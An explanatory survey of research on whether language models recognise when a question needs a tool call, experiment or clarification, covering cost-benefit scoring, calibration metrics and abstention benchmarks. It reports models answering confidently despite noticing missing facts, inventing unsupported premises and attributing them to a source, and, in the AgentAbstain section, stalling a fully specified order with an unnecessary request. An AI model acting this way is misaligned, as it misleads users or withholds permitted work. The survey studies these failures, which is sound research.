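# Can language models judge whether a question needs an experiment or just reasoning?

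## Which questions can reasoning settle, and which need an experiment?

A language model is a computer program that answers written questions by producing text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Most of its abilities come from training on a very large body of writing. It can answer some questions by reasoning. Others depend on something that somebody has to look up, run or measure, and for those a well-reasoned answer may be no better than a guess. Researchers have started to ask whether language models can tell the two kinds of question apart, and whether they act on the difference when they can.

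Without tools, a model can only reason and recall, so many systems let it make tool calls. A tool call is a request to run an outside program, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter (a program that executes code and returns the result). The surrounding software runs the program and adds its output to the text that the model reads next. A model that works in a repeated cycle of acting and reading the results is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent more broadly, to include making plans and delegating tasks to other agents, and adds that the agent does all this with little or no human oversight. With so little oversight, the model itself usually decides whether to check something.

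An empirical check is any act that gets evidence from outside the model's reasoning, such as running code, searching or measuring. An experiment is an empirical check that produces a new observation instead of retrieving a recorded one. Looking up the date of a battle is an empirical check but not an experiment. Thawing a tray of larvae and counting the living ones is an experiment. Running a new program to see what it prints is also an experiment, because nobody has seen the output before, even though the code determines it.

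### Four sources of an answer

This section uses four questions as examples: whether the sum of two odd numbers is odd or even, what a particular long program prints, on what day a minor treaty took effect, and what share of larvae survive a new freezing procedure.

Deduction settles the first question, whether two odd numbers always add up to an even number. An odd number is one more than a multiple of two, so any two can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. This argument covers every pair of odd numbers, so checking examples such as 3 + 5 and 7 + 11 would add nothing.

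The program's output also follows from what is on the page, but working it out takes computation, meaning many small steps that each have to be carried out. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of test tasks around this sort of difference. An easy task is to say what the instruction "print(2+3)" will display. A hard one is to give the result of a 20-round dynamic programming algorithm, in which later rounds build on the stored results of earlier ones. In both cases, the model has learned the rules and has all the information it needs.

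A model can't work out the date of a treaty by reasoning. Unless it learned the date from its training text, it has to look it up. The easiest recall tasks in Sun and colleagues' study ask for facts like the capital of France. The hardest ask about invented people and events, which cannot occur in any training text, so that a model without the lookup tool has nothing to recall.

The question about the larvae needs a new observation, because there is no number to recall until somebody freezes some larvae and counts. Theory can still narrow the range, sometimes by a good deal. This is why Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), who gathered questions of this sort from recent laboratory studies for *SciPredict*, also asked how predictable each result was without the experiment.

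Philosophers draw nearly the same distinction with the terms a priori and a posteriori. A person knows something a priori if the reason for believing it comes from thought alone, and a posteriori if the reason comes from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts the a priori claim that 2 + 2 = 4 with the a posteriori claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two more quarts make four quarts. The second claim is false, because two quarts of water and two quarts of carbon tetrachloride do not make four quarts. Deduction and computation are a priori, and new observation is a posteriori. Recall fits neither category because, on the encyclopedia's account, memory and testimony mainly pass on a justification that came from somewhere else. When a model recalls a date or a theorem, the justification comes from someone's record or proof.

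### The need for a check depends on the reasoner

Programmers routinely run programs whose code and inputs they can read, and they are right to, because a reasoner who makes mistakes cannot trust a long deduction. Suppose someone working out a program's output by hand gets each step right 99 times in 100 and never catches an error. The chance of getting every step right is about 82 percent over 20 steps (0.99 to the power 20) and about 13 percent over 200. The philosophers' division treats the short and long programs alike, because an ideal reasoner could deduce the output of either without running it.

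The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* describes a man who carefully adds several numbers in his head while preparing his tax return. His belief in the sum is justified a priori. He then gets a different figure on a calculator and will probably accept it instead. His new belief about the same sum rests on experience, namely what the display reads and the calculator's record of reliability. The Stanford entry goes further, citing philosopher John Hawthorne's argument that even a carefully worked proof can lose its justifying force for someone who learns that he has a bad track record with proofs. A reasoner's past error rate is therefore an empirical reason to check his reasoning.

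A question can need a check for two reasons. The need is question-relative when the answer depends on information that no reasoner could get by thinking, as with the larvae or tonight's weather. It is reasoner-relative when the answer could be worked out or remembered, but this particular reasoner can't do so reliably. Examples are trillion-scale multiplication and the treaty date, which one model may have learned and another not.

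Earlier studies of tool use mostly had people, or a strong model, give each question a fixed label as needing a tool or not. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether a particular model needs a tool for a question. The model attempts each question ten times without tools, with settings that allow its answers to vary. A tool counts as necessary for that model on that question if the model fails even once.

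Their counts show that the need for outside help depends on the model, which a single label per question would have hidden. The arithmetic set had 4,000 problems, from one-step additions to multi-digit multiplication and long chains of sums. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needed a calculator on 578 of them, about 14 percent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller one from Meta, needed it on 2,085, about 52 percent. On 817 factual questions, the rates for the four models in the study were much closer, between 26 and 31 percent, but the models did not all fail on the same questions.

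The standard is strict. A model that answers a given problem correctly 95 times in 100 has only about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten independent runs without an error, so the test will often class a tool as necessary for a model that is nearly always right. Cheng and colleagues defend this on the practical grounds that a model may still benefit from outside help if it only sometimes gets an answer right. How strict the test should be surely depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, since an error rate of one in twenty is tolerable in a pub quiz but not in drug dosing.

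### Why trying cases may not be enough

It would be easy to conclude that a check is always the safer course. Number theory has a well-known warning against that.

Pólya's conjecture, from 1919, is about how many prime factors whole numbers have, counting repeats. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 has two, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The conjecture is that, for every x ≥ 2, at most half of the numbers from 1 to x have an even number of prime factors. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, exactly half do: 1 (which has none), 4, 6, 9 and 10. The conjecture can also be written with the Liouville function λ(n), which is +1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. If L(x) is the sum of λ(n) for all n from 1 to x, the conjecture is that L(x) ≤ 0 for every x ≥ 2.

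Humphries (2011) reports in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* that the numerical evidence at the time consisted of calculations up to x = 1,500, all consistent with Pólya's conjecture. In 1958 Haselgrove announced a disproof, and Tanaka later showed that the conjecture first fails at x = 906,150,257. Someone who started at 2 and tested a million values a day would have found only confirmations for almost two and a half years.

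Checking individual numbers can refute a claim about all numbers but can't prove it. An argument first cast doubt on Pólya's conjecture. Before anyone had a counterexample, Ingham showed that the conjecture would imply an exact arithmetical relation among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Such a relation seemed very unlikely, and Humphries writes that the disproof came as no major surprise.

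He also describes a variant in which the computed cases and the theoretical argument point even more strongly in opposite directions. Mossinghoff and Trudgian divided each λ(n) by the fourth root of n before adding, and calculated the new total up to x = 1,000,000,000,000. It was negative at every point from x = 11 up to that limit. They still conjectured that it changes sign infinitely often, because a modified form of Ingham's argument also applies to it.

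A language model with a code interpreter can test the first million cases of almost any simple claim about numbers in moments. This is unnecessary for the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even, which two lines of algebra can prove. Testing Pólya's conjecture this way would be reasonable, but it wouldn't settle whether the conjecture is true. Both claims are about all whole numbers, and their wording doesn't show which one a short proof will settle.

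### Monitoring, control and two kinds of error

To decide well whether to check, a reasoner has to judge how reliable its own answer would be and then act on that judgment. Psychologists call this metacognition. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) describes it as an exchange between two levels. The object-level is ordinary mental work, such as remembering a name, and the meta-level holds a running model of that work. Monitoring updates the model with information about how the work is going. Through control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops an action at the object-level. Control provides no information about the object-level, so it depends on monitoring, but either can fail while the other works.

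Nelson and Narens's running example is a student preparing for an exam, who judges how well they have learned each item and moves on when that seems good enough. This judgment can be badly wrong. In one experiment they report, people who were told to study each item until they were sure of a perfect score on the coming test then recalled 49 percent. Most likely this was a failure of monitoring, in which people stopped studying because they overestimated how well they knew the items. Some may have just grown tired of studying, though, and Nelson and Narens wanted more research on the role of motivation.

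Work on language models now uses the same two terms. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), is organized around the loop of monitoring and control, but reports no agreed definition of metacognition. Many papers use the word when a model merely reviews and revises its output. The narrower psychological sense is more useful for the decision to check. In that sense, monitoring is the model's estimate of whether it can answer reliably unaided, and control is the action that follows, either calling a tool or answering directly.

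When deciding whether to run a check, a model can skip one it needs or run one it doesn't. Cheng and colleagues sort every question into four groups, by whether the model needed the tool and whether it called it. The model made an error in the two groups where these don't match. Skipping a needed check can produce a wrong answer that looks exactly like a right one. Running a needless check wastes money and time, and Sun and colleagues point out that the waste adds up when an agent makes dozens of such decisions in a session.

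Any fair score has to count both the needed checks a model skips and the needless checks it runs, because a model can avoid the first error by calling a tool on every question and the second by never calling one.

Each error can also come from either half of the loop, the model's estimate of its own limits or its use of that estimate. Suppose a model multiplies two nine-digit numbers without the calculator and gets the product wrong. It may have misjudged the problem as easy, or its internal state may have registered the problem as too hard and it answered anyway. A user who sees only the wrong product cannot tell which happened. Fixing the first fault means improving the model's estimate of its limits, while fixing the second means getting the model to use the estimate it already has.

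## How is a model's decision to check or not to check scored?

Skipping a check can be the right decision even when the answer turns out to be wrong, because checking uses resources and the answer may have been very likely to be right. Fair scoring requires comparing the decision with what was sensible before the outcome was known.

The usual standard is the value of information, which *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces to Ronald Howard's 1966 work. Information has value when it improves a decision, and it is worth getting only if the expected improvement outweighs the resources needed to get it.

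### When a check is worth its cost

Let p₀ be the probability that the model's answer is wrong if it doesn't check, and p₁ the probability that it is wrong if it does. An error costs L and a check costs c. Answering directly then has an expected cost of p₀L, and checking first has an expected cost of p₁L + c. Checking is cheaper when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

Suppose an error costs $50, a check costs $2, and checking cuts the chance of error from 10 percent to 2 percent. The expected loss from errors falls from $5 to $1, a saving of $4 for a $2 check, so the model should check. If the chance of error without the check were only 5 percent, checking would save $1.50, which is less than the check costs, so the model should not check. The break-even chance of error without the check is 6 percent, given by p₁ + c/L, where p₁ is the chance of error after checking, c is the cost of the check, and L is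 the cost of an error.

A model that estimates its error rate at 5 percent when the true rate is 10 percent will skip a check it should run. It has applied the rule correctly to a wrong estimate, and the mistake costs $2 on average each time. Real models seem to make similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan and colleagues, 2025), the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were systematically too high. A wrong estimate does no harm when it leads to the same decision as the true rate. A model that estimates its error rate at 15 percent when the true rate is 40 percent still checks, because both figures are above 6 percent.

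The break-even point depends on how much an error costs. It drops to just over 2 percent if an error costs $5,000 instead of $50, and rises to 12 percent if an error costs $20. A fixed instruction such as "check whenever you are less than 90 percent sure" will therefore be wrong for many tasks. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a related decision, whether an agent should interrupt its user with a question. Its method weighs the expected gain from asking against the effort required of the user. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds and other hand-tuned baselines.

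*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) derives the same condition for tool calls, but with a reward for right answers instead of a penalty for wrong ones. In both versions, the benefit is a difference between two probabilities, and it may not be positive because a check can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The ToolGate study measured how often tool calls corrected or spoiled an agent's answers. The agent could look at images and call tools that read text or detect objects in them. Liu and colleagues made it commit to an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8 percent of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, they gave the model a false report that an object plainly in the picture was absent. The model's average probability of answering that it could see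 the object was 0.14, compared with 0.99 when the report was true.

The other 78.3 percent of calls had no immediate effect on whether the answer was right. That alone doesn't show they were wasted, since the $2 check in the example is well worth running even though it may change the answer in only about 8 cases out of 100. The net gain of 1.9 percentage points per call is more informative. If an error costs $50, that gain is worth 95 cents, so calls like these would not be worth making at $2 each. However, some of them may have helped at a later step, and a question asked straight after the call would not detect that.

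### Scoring the model's estimate of its own reliability

The rule needs a value for p₀, and the obvious source is the model's stated confidence that it can answer correctly unaided. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the model is right. Discrimination is how well it separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first. It sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

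ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of those answers that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The score depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a right answer picked at random has a higher rating than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting as half:

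AUROC = P(f_right > f_wrong) + ½ P(f_right = f_wrong)

Random guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it also works for ratings that are not probabilities.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability f and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

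Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. A model that always states 50 percent scores 0.25.

Here is how two imaginary models would score on the same 100 questions, if each got 80 of them right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all 100 | 95% on 80 questions, 20% on the other 20 |
| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 76 of the 80, and 4 of the 20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
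| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but Model A's confidence doesn't help it choose what to check. With time for only 20 checks, Model A would have to pick answers at random, and its picks would include 4 of its 20 errors on average. Model B would pick its 20 low-confidence answers, which include 16 errors.

The difference can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a check now costs $10 and still reduces the chance of error to 2 percent. For Model A, each check would save an expected $9, which is less than its price, so the model runs none and its 20 errors cost $1,000. For Model B, a check saves an expected $39 on a low-confidence answer but only $1.50 on any other. It checks the 20 low-confidence answers for $200, and the remaining errors cost about $220, for a total of $420.

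A model can also have good discrimination and poor calibration. A model that states 99 percent confidence on every right answer and 98 percent on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but it would hardly ever check anything if it put those numbers into the rule. Anyone with a record of its past answers could fix this fairly easily by having it check whenever its confidence is below 98.5 percent. No such adjustment would help Model A, because its ratings are all the same.

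Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, tested whether a model's ratings could be used to decide when it should retry a problem. They required an AUROC of at least 0.60 for discrimination and an ECE of at most 0.15 for calibration. The discrimination threshold is low, since at 0.60 a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one only three times in five.

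Researchers don't always distinguish calibration from discrimination. Sehwag and colleagues describe human experts as strongly calibrated because their accuracy rises with their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 isn't a probability, so this is evidence of discrimination. Liu and colleagues define the two separately in their metacognition survey, but elsewhere in it they list AUROC, a measure of discrimination, among typical calibration measures.

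The survey also warns against comparing models on discrimination alone, because the score can reflect skill at the task as well as self-knowledge. Psychologists try to separate the two with the M-ratio, which divides a measure of how well confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers by a measure of skill at the task. Other outputs need other scores, such as the Matthews correlation for yes-or-no decisions and the interval score for forecasts given as a range.

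### Was the check needed?

Scoring the decision itself requires an answer key that shows, for each question, whether a check was worth running. A single run can't supply this key because it shows the outcome only with the check or only without it. Researchers have used four substitutes.

The easiest method is to have people, or a strong language model, label each question as needing a check or not. This works well when the need depends only on the question, as with tonight's weather. Cheng and colleagues object that studies using such labels have mostly kept to obvious cases, like fetching the weather or paraphrasing a paragraph. On harder questions, one label can't fit every model. Their counts imply that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct differ in whether they need to check on at least 1,507 of the 4,000 arithmetic problems, and on each of those a shared label is wrong for one of the two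 models.

Testing each model without tools produces labels specific to that model. Sun and colleagues give the model one attempt at each question and label a tool necessary if it fails. These labels are noisy for borderline questions. If a model gets a question right 60 percent of the time, a tool will still be labeled necessary in about four tests out of ten. Cheng and colleagues give the model several attempts and label a tool necessary if any of them fails, so the result depends on the number of attempts. Averaged over their four models, the share of arithmetic problems labeled as needing a tool was 26.2 percent with five attempts and 34.7 percent with fifteen.

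A more serious gap is that failure without a tool reveals only p₀, while the rule depends on p₀ − p₁. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that a single label combines: whether the model needs help (necessity), whether the tool would improve its answer (utility), and whether the improvement justifies the cost (affordability). They ran each question once without a tool and once with a required tool call. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had to describe 500 people, places and other entities, it fell short on 350 without web search. Searching improved only 44 percent of those answers and made 32 percent of the other 150 worse.

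Their most extreme case is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on word problems with very large numbers. It got 14 percent right when it could use a calculator on a fifth of the problems, and 2 percent when it used one on nearly all of them. It clearly needed help with the arithmetic, but it often failed to work the calculator into its solution. A score based on need alone would have counted those calculator calls as good decisions.

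Answering every question both with and without a laboratory experiment is usually too expensive, and a model's failure to predict a result doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted it. Sehwag and colleagues instead asked experts to rate how feasible it was to answer each question without the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). The experts' own predictions were right about 5 percent of the time on questions rated 1 and about 80 percent of the time on questions rated 5. Models were also more accurate on questions that experts rated as more feasible, which suggests that the ratings apply to some degree to other reasoners. But each expert judged what could be predicted with the knowledge they had. A model that has read more widely might be able to predict a result that the expert could not, and scoring it against the expert's rating would then wrongly count its decision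 to skip the experiment as a mistake.

The closest measure of p₀ − p₁ comes from taking the tool away and seeing whether results get worse. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents each try to fix 200 software bugs twice, once free to run code and once told not to run the project's tests or scripts. In 547 of the 600 pairs of attempts, the outcome was the same both times. The agent succeeded only when free to run code in 29 pairs, and only when restricted in 24.

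An agent's behavior varies from run to run, so some of those 53 differences would probably have appeared even if both attempts had been made under the same conditions. If each difference were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 24 would occur more than half the time. The experiment is good evidence that running code helped only a little on average for these bugs. It can't identify which bugs running code was decisive for, because that would take many attempts at each bug under both conditions.

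Chance also inflates the score of the ideal policy that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, which takes the better of the two results, with or without search, on each question. On the entity descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it, while the ideal policy scored 0.94. This gap overstates how much GPT-5.5 could gain by choosing better when to search, because its answers vary between runs, and the better of two varying scores will on average be higher than either, even if searching does nothing.

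Removing a tool also measures only how much the agent's chosen checks helped, and better checks may have been available. Lin and colleagues looked at bugs that an agent failed to repair under both conditions. Where the agent had tested its repair, its own tests had passed at least once in 81 percent of cases for Anthropic's Claude Code and in every case for OpenAI's Codex. Removing tests that miss the fault will make little difference to the results, even where a better test would have caught it.

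## Do models notice when the given facts do not determine the answer?

Lin and colleagues could not tell which bugs an agent needed to run code for. It is much easier to show that a model needs outside help when someone removes a necessary fact from a solvable problem, because reasoning alone cannot then produce the answer. A model that notices the missing fact can ask for it or decline to give a definite answer. Researchers call both responses abstention.

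### Finding the missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) expresses such problems as constraint satisfaction problems. Each has variables, the values each variable may take, constraints that relate the variables, the values already known, and a target variable whose value answers the question. A problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values do not determine the target. *QuestBench* uses problems in which one more value would determine it, and has the model choose what to ask from a list.

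Suppose Maya buys some apples and 4 pears, each piece of fruit costs $2, and the question is how much she spends. Let a be the number of apples, b the number of pears, n the total number of fruit, p the price and y the amount she spends:

n = a + b

y = p × n

b = 4, p = 2

To find the total cost y, the model needs the price per fruit p and the number of fruit n. The problem gives p, but n is the number of apples a plus the number of pears b, and only b is known. If a is 3, Maya spends $14, and if a is 5, she spends $18. Both fit the premises, so the premises do not determine the answer, and the model should ask how many apples she bought. Asking for the total number of fruit would also work. Asking how many pears she bought would not help because the problem already gives that number. Asking how many bags she brought would not help either because that number, though unknown, doesn't affect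 the cost.

The benchmark has four families of problems. The logic problems give rules about a person called Alice, for example that she is stubborn if she is jittery and strange. The model must find which trait, if known, would determine whether she has another. In the planning problems, the model is given only part of how some blocks are stacked and needs the shortest series of moves to a goal. Sometimes that series is the same whatever the unknown part looks like, so the correct answer is that no question is needed. The other two families are school math problems, one in words and one in equations.

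These are the percentages of problems for which each model chose a right question, without worked examples or an instruction to reason first:

| | Logic | Planning | Math in equations | Math in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
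| Search program, up to 10 steps deep | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

Guessing explains part of the difference between families, since the math problems offered 3.5 options on average, the logic problems 38, and the planning problems 46. But a simple search program found nearly all the answers, so a methodical solver could handle the hard families too. Telling the models to reason first had no consistent effect. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's planning score to 34.0 percent and lowered GPT-4o's to 16.4 percent.

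To test whether the models did poorly because they couldn't do the logic, Li and colleagues had them solve the problems with a missing fact restored, then rescored each model only on problems where it had solved at least one completed version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed this filter on 1,120 of the 1,150 logic problems, but it chose a right question for only 30.8 percent of them, barely more than before. The filter is lenient because the completed logic problems have yes-or-no answers that a model can guess. On the planning problems, where guessing helps little, the filter raised GPT-4o's score from 24.5 to 33.4 percent.

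Solving the complete problem predicts spotting the missing information, but not strongly. The rank correlation between the two skills was between 0.22 and 0.40 in the four families, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Noticing that something was missing also did not predict naming it well, with correlations of about 0.1 for logic and planning and under 0.3 for math. About 42 percent of the planning problems were incomplete, and the models could answer "not sure" to these. GPT-4o gave that answer in 0.7 percent of all cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6 percent.

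Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are better at noticing. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to problems with up to four missing facts and tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The math problems had become so easy for models that they had to add a harder version. When asked how many facts were missing from the logic problems, the models answered "none" for only 0.6 percent of the incomplete ones, though the question itself is a strong hint that something is missing.

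The models were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model identified the right pair more than 40 percent of the time. They answered correctly once they had every missing value, so the difficulty was in working out what to ask. General remarks in a model's reasoning about needing more information barely predicted whether it would gather enough. Mentioning the relevant facts by name was a better predictor.

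### Recognizing an unclear question without raising it

Users rarely warn a model that they may have left something out. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how models recognize ambiguity when asked about it with how they raise it unprompted. Ambiguous questions are slightly different from underspecified ones. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions, so the missing fact is which version the user meant.

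The researchers sampled 1,000 questions from an existing collection, in which human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. They gave two tests to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, none newer than GPT-4.1. In the first, the model had to classify each question as ambiguous or not. In the second, it had to answer the question, and another model checked whether the response asked for clarification.

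Nine of the ten models recognized more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to identify them, and GPT-4o recognized 80.3 percent. But the models asked for clarification on only 0.2 to 4.9 percent of these questions when answering them. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask even less often.

Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognize ambiguity but don't show it, though their figures suggest that the models recognize it less well than this implies. GPT-4o also called 62 percent of the clear questions ambiguous. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question gives scores from 51 to 62 percent, and random guessing would give 50. Much of the apparent recognition may be a tendency to call almost any question ambiguous once ambiguity is mentioned. A model that acted on these judgments would often ask for clarification it didn't need. Claude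 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so at a slightly higher rate for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

The low rate of asking is still striking, although the models had instructions to answer directly, which may have discouraged them.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, can be less likely than other models to abstain when a problem is missing a premise. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a number from each of 582 school math problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, abstained on only 16.5 percent of the incomplete problems. It wrote an average of about 3,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) on them, compared with 1,200 on complete ones. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, abstained on 46.9 percent and wrote about 200 tokens on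 average.

In 95.5 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt in its reasoning that the question was solvable, on average by the second step, but then carried on. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", it worked for several minutes and answered 2. Long reasoning doesn't always make models less likely to abstain. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 55.7 percent of the incomplete problems, more than GPT-4o did. But Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason worsened abstention by 24 percent on average across 20 datasets.

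The likely cause is training that rewards right answers on problems that always have one. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way. Its accuracy on a set of competition math problems rose from 37 to 65 percent, but its score on 274 incomplete problems fell from 22.8 to 8.7. The scoring favors asking for the missing fact and gives the least credit for silently inventing it. When the researchers instead made about 30 percent of the training problems incomplete and rewarded useful responses to them, the score on incomplete problems rose to 51.7 and accuracy on the competition problems was 64 percent.

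Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often a model notices that information is missing but answers anyway. A larger Qwen3 reasoning model identified the missing information in its reasoning on 52.9 percent of incomplete problems, but abstained on only 21.1 percent. Telling it to check for missing information before answering raised abstention to 65.8 percent, but lowered correct answers on complete problems from 97.5 to 94.0 percent.

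Very little training can also change this. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B gave an unsupported answer in 135 of the 316 cases where its reasoning had identified the gap. After ten training steps, it did so in 16 of 356. The failure is therefore often one of control, in Nelson and Narens's sense. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between a model's internal grasp of whether a question is solvable and the answer it gives.

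People seem to stop sooner than reasoning models when a question lacks the facts needed to answer it. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that 83 participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The reasoning models in the study abstained less reliably than the participants, even though at most about the first quarter of the models' working was enough to identify what was missing. The comparison somewhat favors the participants, because they had seen examples and had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" before doing anything else.

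Studies that vary the amount of thinking within one model also give mixed results. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric cases. When a case gave too little information, the model made a premature diagnosis 24.2 percent of the time with no thinking, 18.9 percent with a thinking budget of 128 tokens, and 23.2 percent with a budget of 2,048. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested the same model on questions whose answers came from pages written after a cut-off date. Without a search tool, thinking cut its rate of correct abstention from 45.0 to 6.7 percent. Thinking also raised the share of answerable questions it attempted from 69.9 to 95.9 percent, so it seems to have made the model more likely to answer in general. In some cases where the model stopped abstaining, it may instead have denied that the event had happened, which the study counts separately.

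A model that notices when a fact is missing can still accept an unsupported one in its place. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem that asks for a total in dollars but gives no price. The model replied that the total could not be determined when the question began with the irrelevant claim that Jones was born in Ohio, but answered $42 without comment when it began with an invented price of $3 each. That answer is reasonable if the model took the price as a supposition. With some reading passages, however, models stated that the invented premise came from the passage itself, which is harder to excuse.

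### Results for current models

The newest models still vary a lot in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then tested them again with the right option replaced by a wrong one. A model that detected the difference should have abstained far more often the second time, but the largest increase was 11.1 percentage points, and only two models showed a statistically clear change. Abstention rates differed much more between models. With the right option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 percent of the time. The test also depends on knowledge, because a model that lacks the scientific knowledge cannot detect that the right option is missing.

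An overall success rate can hide poor performance on tasks that call for clarification. *NFTBench* (2026) tested agents on tasks involving NFTs, which are digital tokens of ownership. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of 213 tasks. On the 13 tasks that called for clarification, however, Opus succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek on 6, though 13 tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

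*AgentAbstain* (2026) gives examples of models acting without enough information and asking for information they did not need. Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a patient's chart record when the instruction visibly lacked a detail. Claude Opus 4.7 delayed a fully specified order to ask for an unnecessary customer account ID.

### Asking a person and running an experiment

Asking a person for a fact is also an empirical check. Huang and colleagues compare it to an experiment, using an example from medicine. A doctor can get a missing fact by asking the patient, ordering a test or running a clinical study. In each case, the doctor must see that the known facts don't settle the matter and choose a step that would narrow the possibilities.

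The order in which a model asks for facts can matter too. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. On tasks built from diagnostic guidelines, models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they obtained every fact they needed.

A model can skip either kind of check and still guess the right answer. On three sets of medical questions, a Qwen3 model chose the right option 58 to 69 percent of the time when it had only partial information, and 86 to 91 percent of the time when it had all of it. Huang and colleagues therefore use separate scores for whether the model gathered enough information and whether its answer was right.

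The main difference between asking a user and running an experiment is that the user usually knows the fact already, while the experiment has to produce it. A question may take a few seconds and a clinical study several years, so a chance of error that justifies asking the question may not justify running the study. The benchmark treats every question as requiring the same effort, so it doesn't capture this difference. Each of its problems also has some set of questions that is guaranteed to settle it. Laboratory work may not settle a problem, because a measurement can be too noisy or the researcher may not have thought of the variable that matters.

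Experiments also cannot supply details that the user left out of the request, such as which version of *Annie* they had in mind.

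## Do models use tools when they need them, and only then?

*Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on multiplication problems of increasing size and let it choose between working in words and running code. It used words for small products and code for very large ones, and got both right. It made its mistakes on mid-sized products, which were a little too long for it to do reliably in words. Overall, it got 84 percent right, and 100 percent when the prompt told it to use code. Two weaker models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5, got every product right without that prompt because they wrote code for anything slightly difficult.

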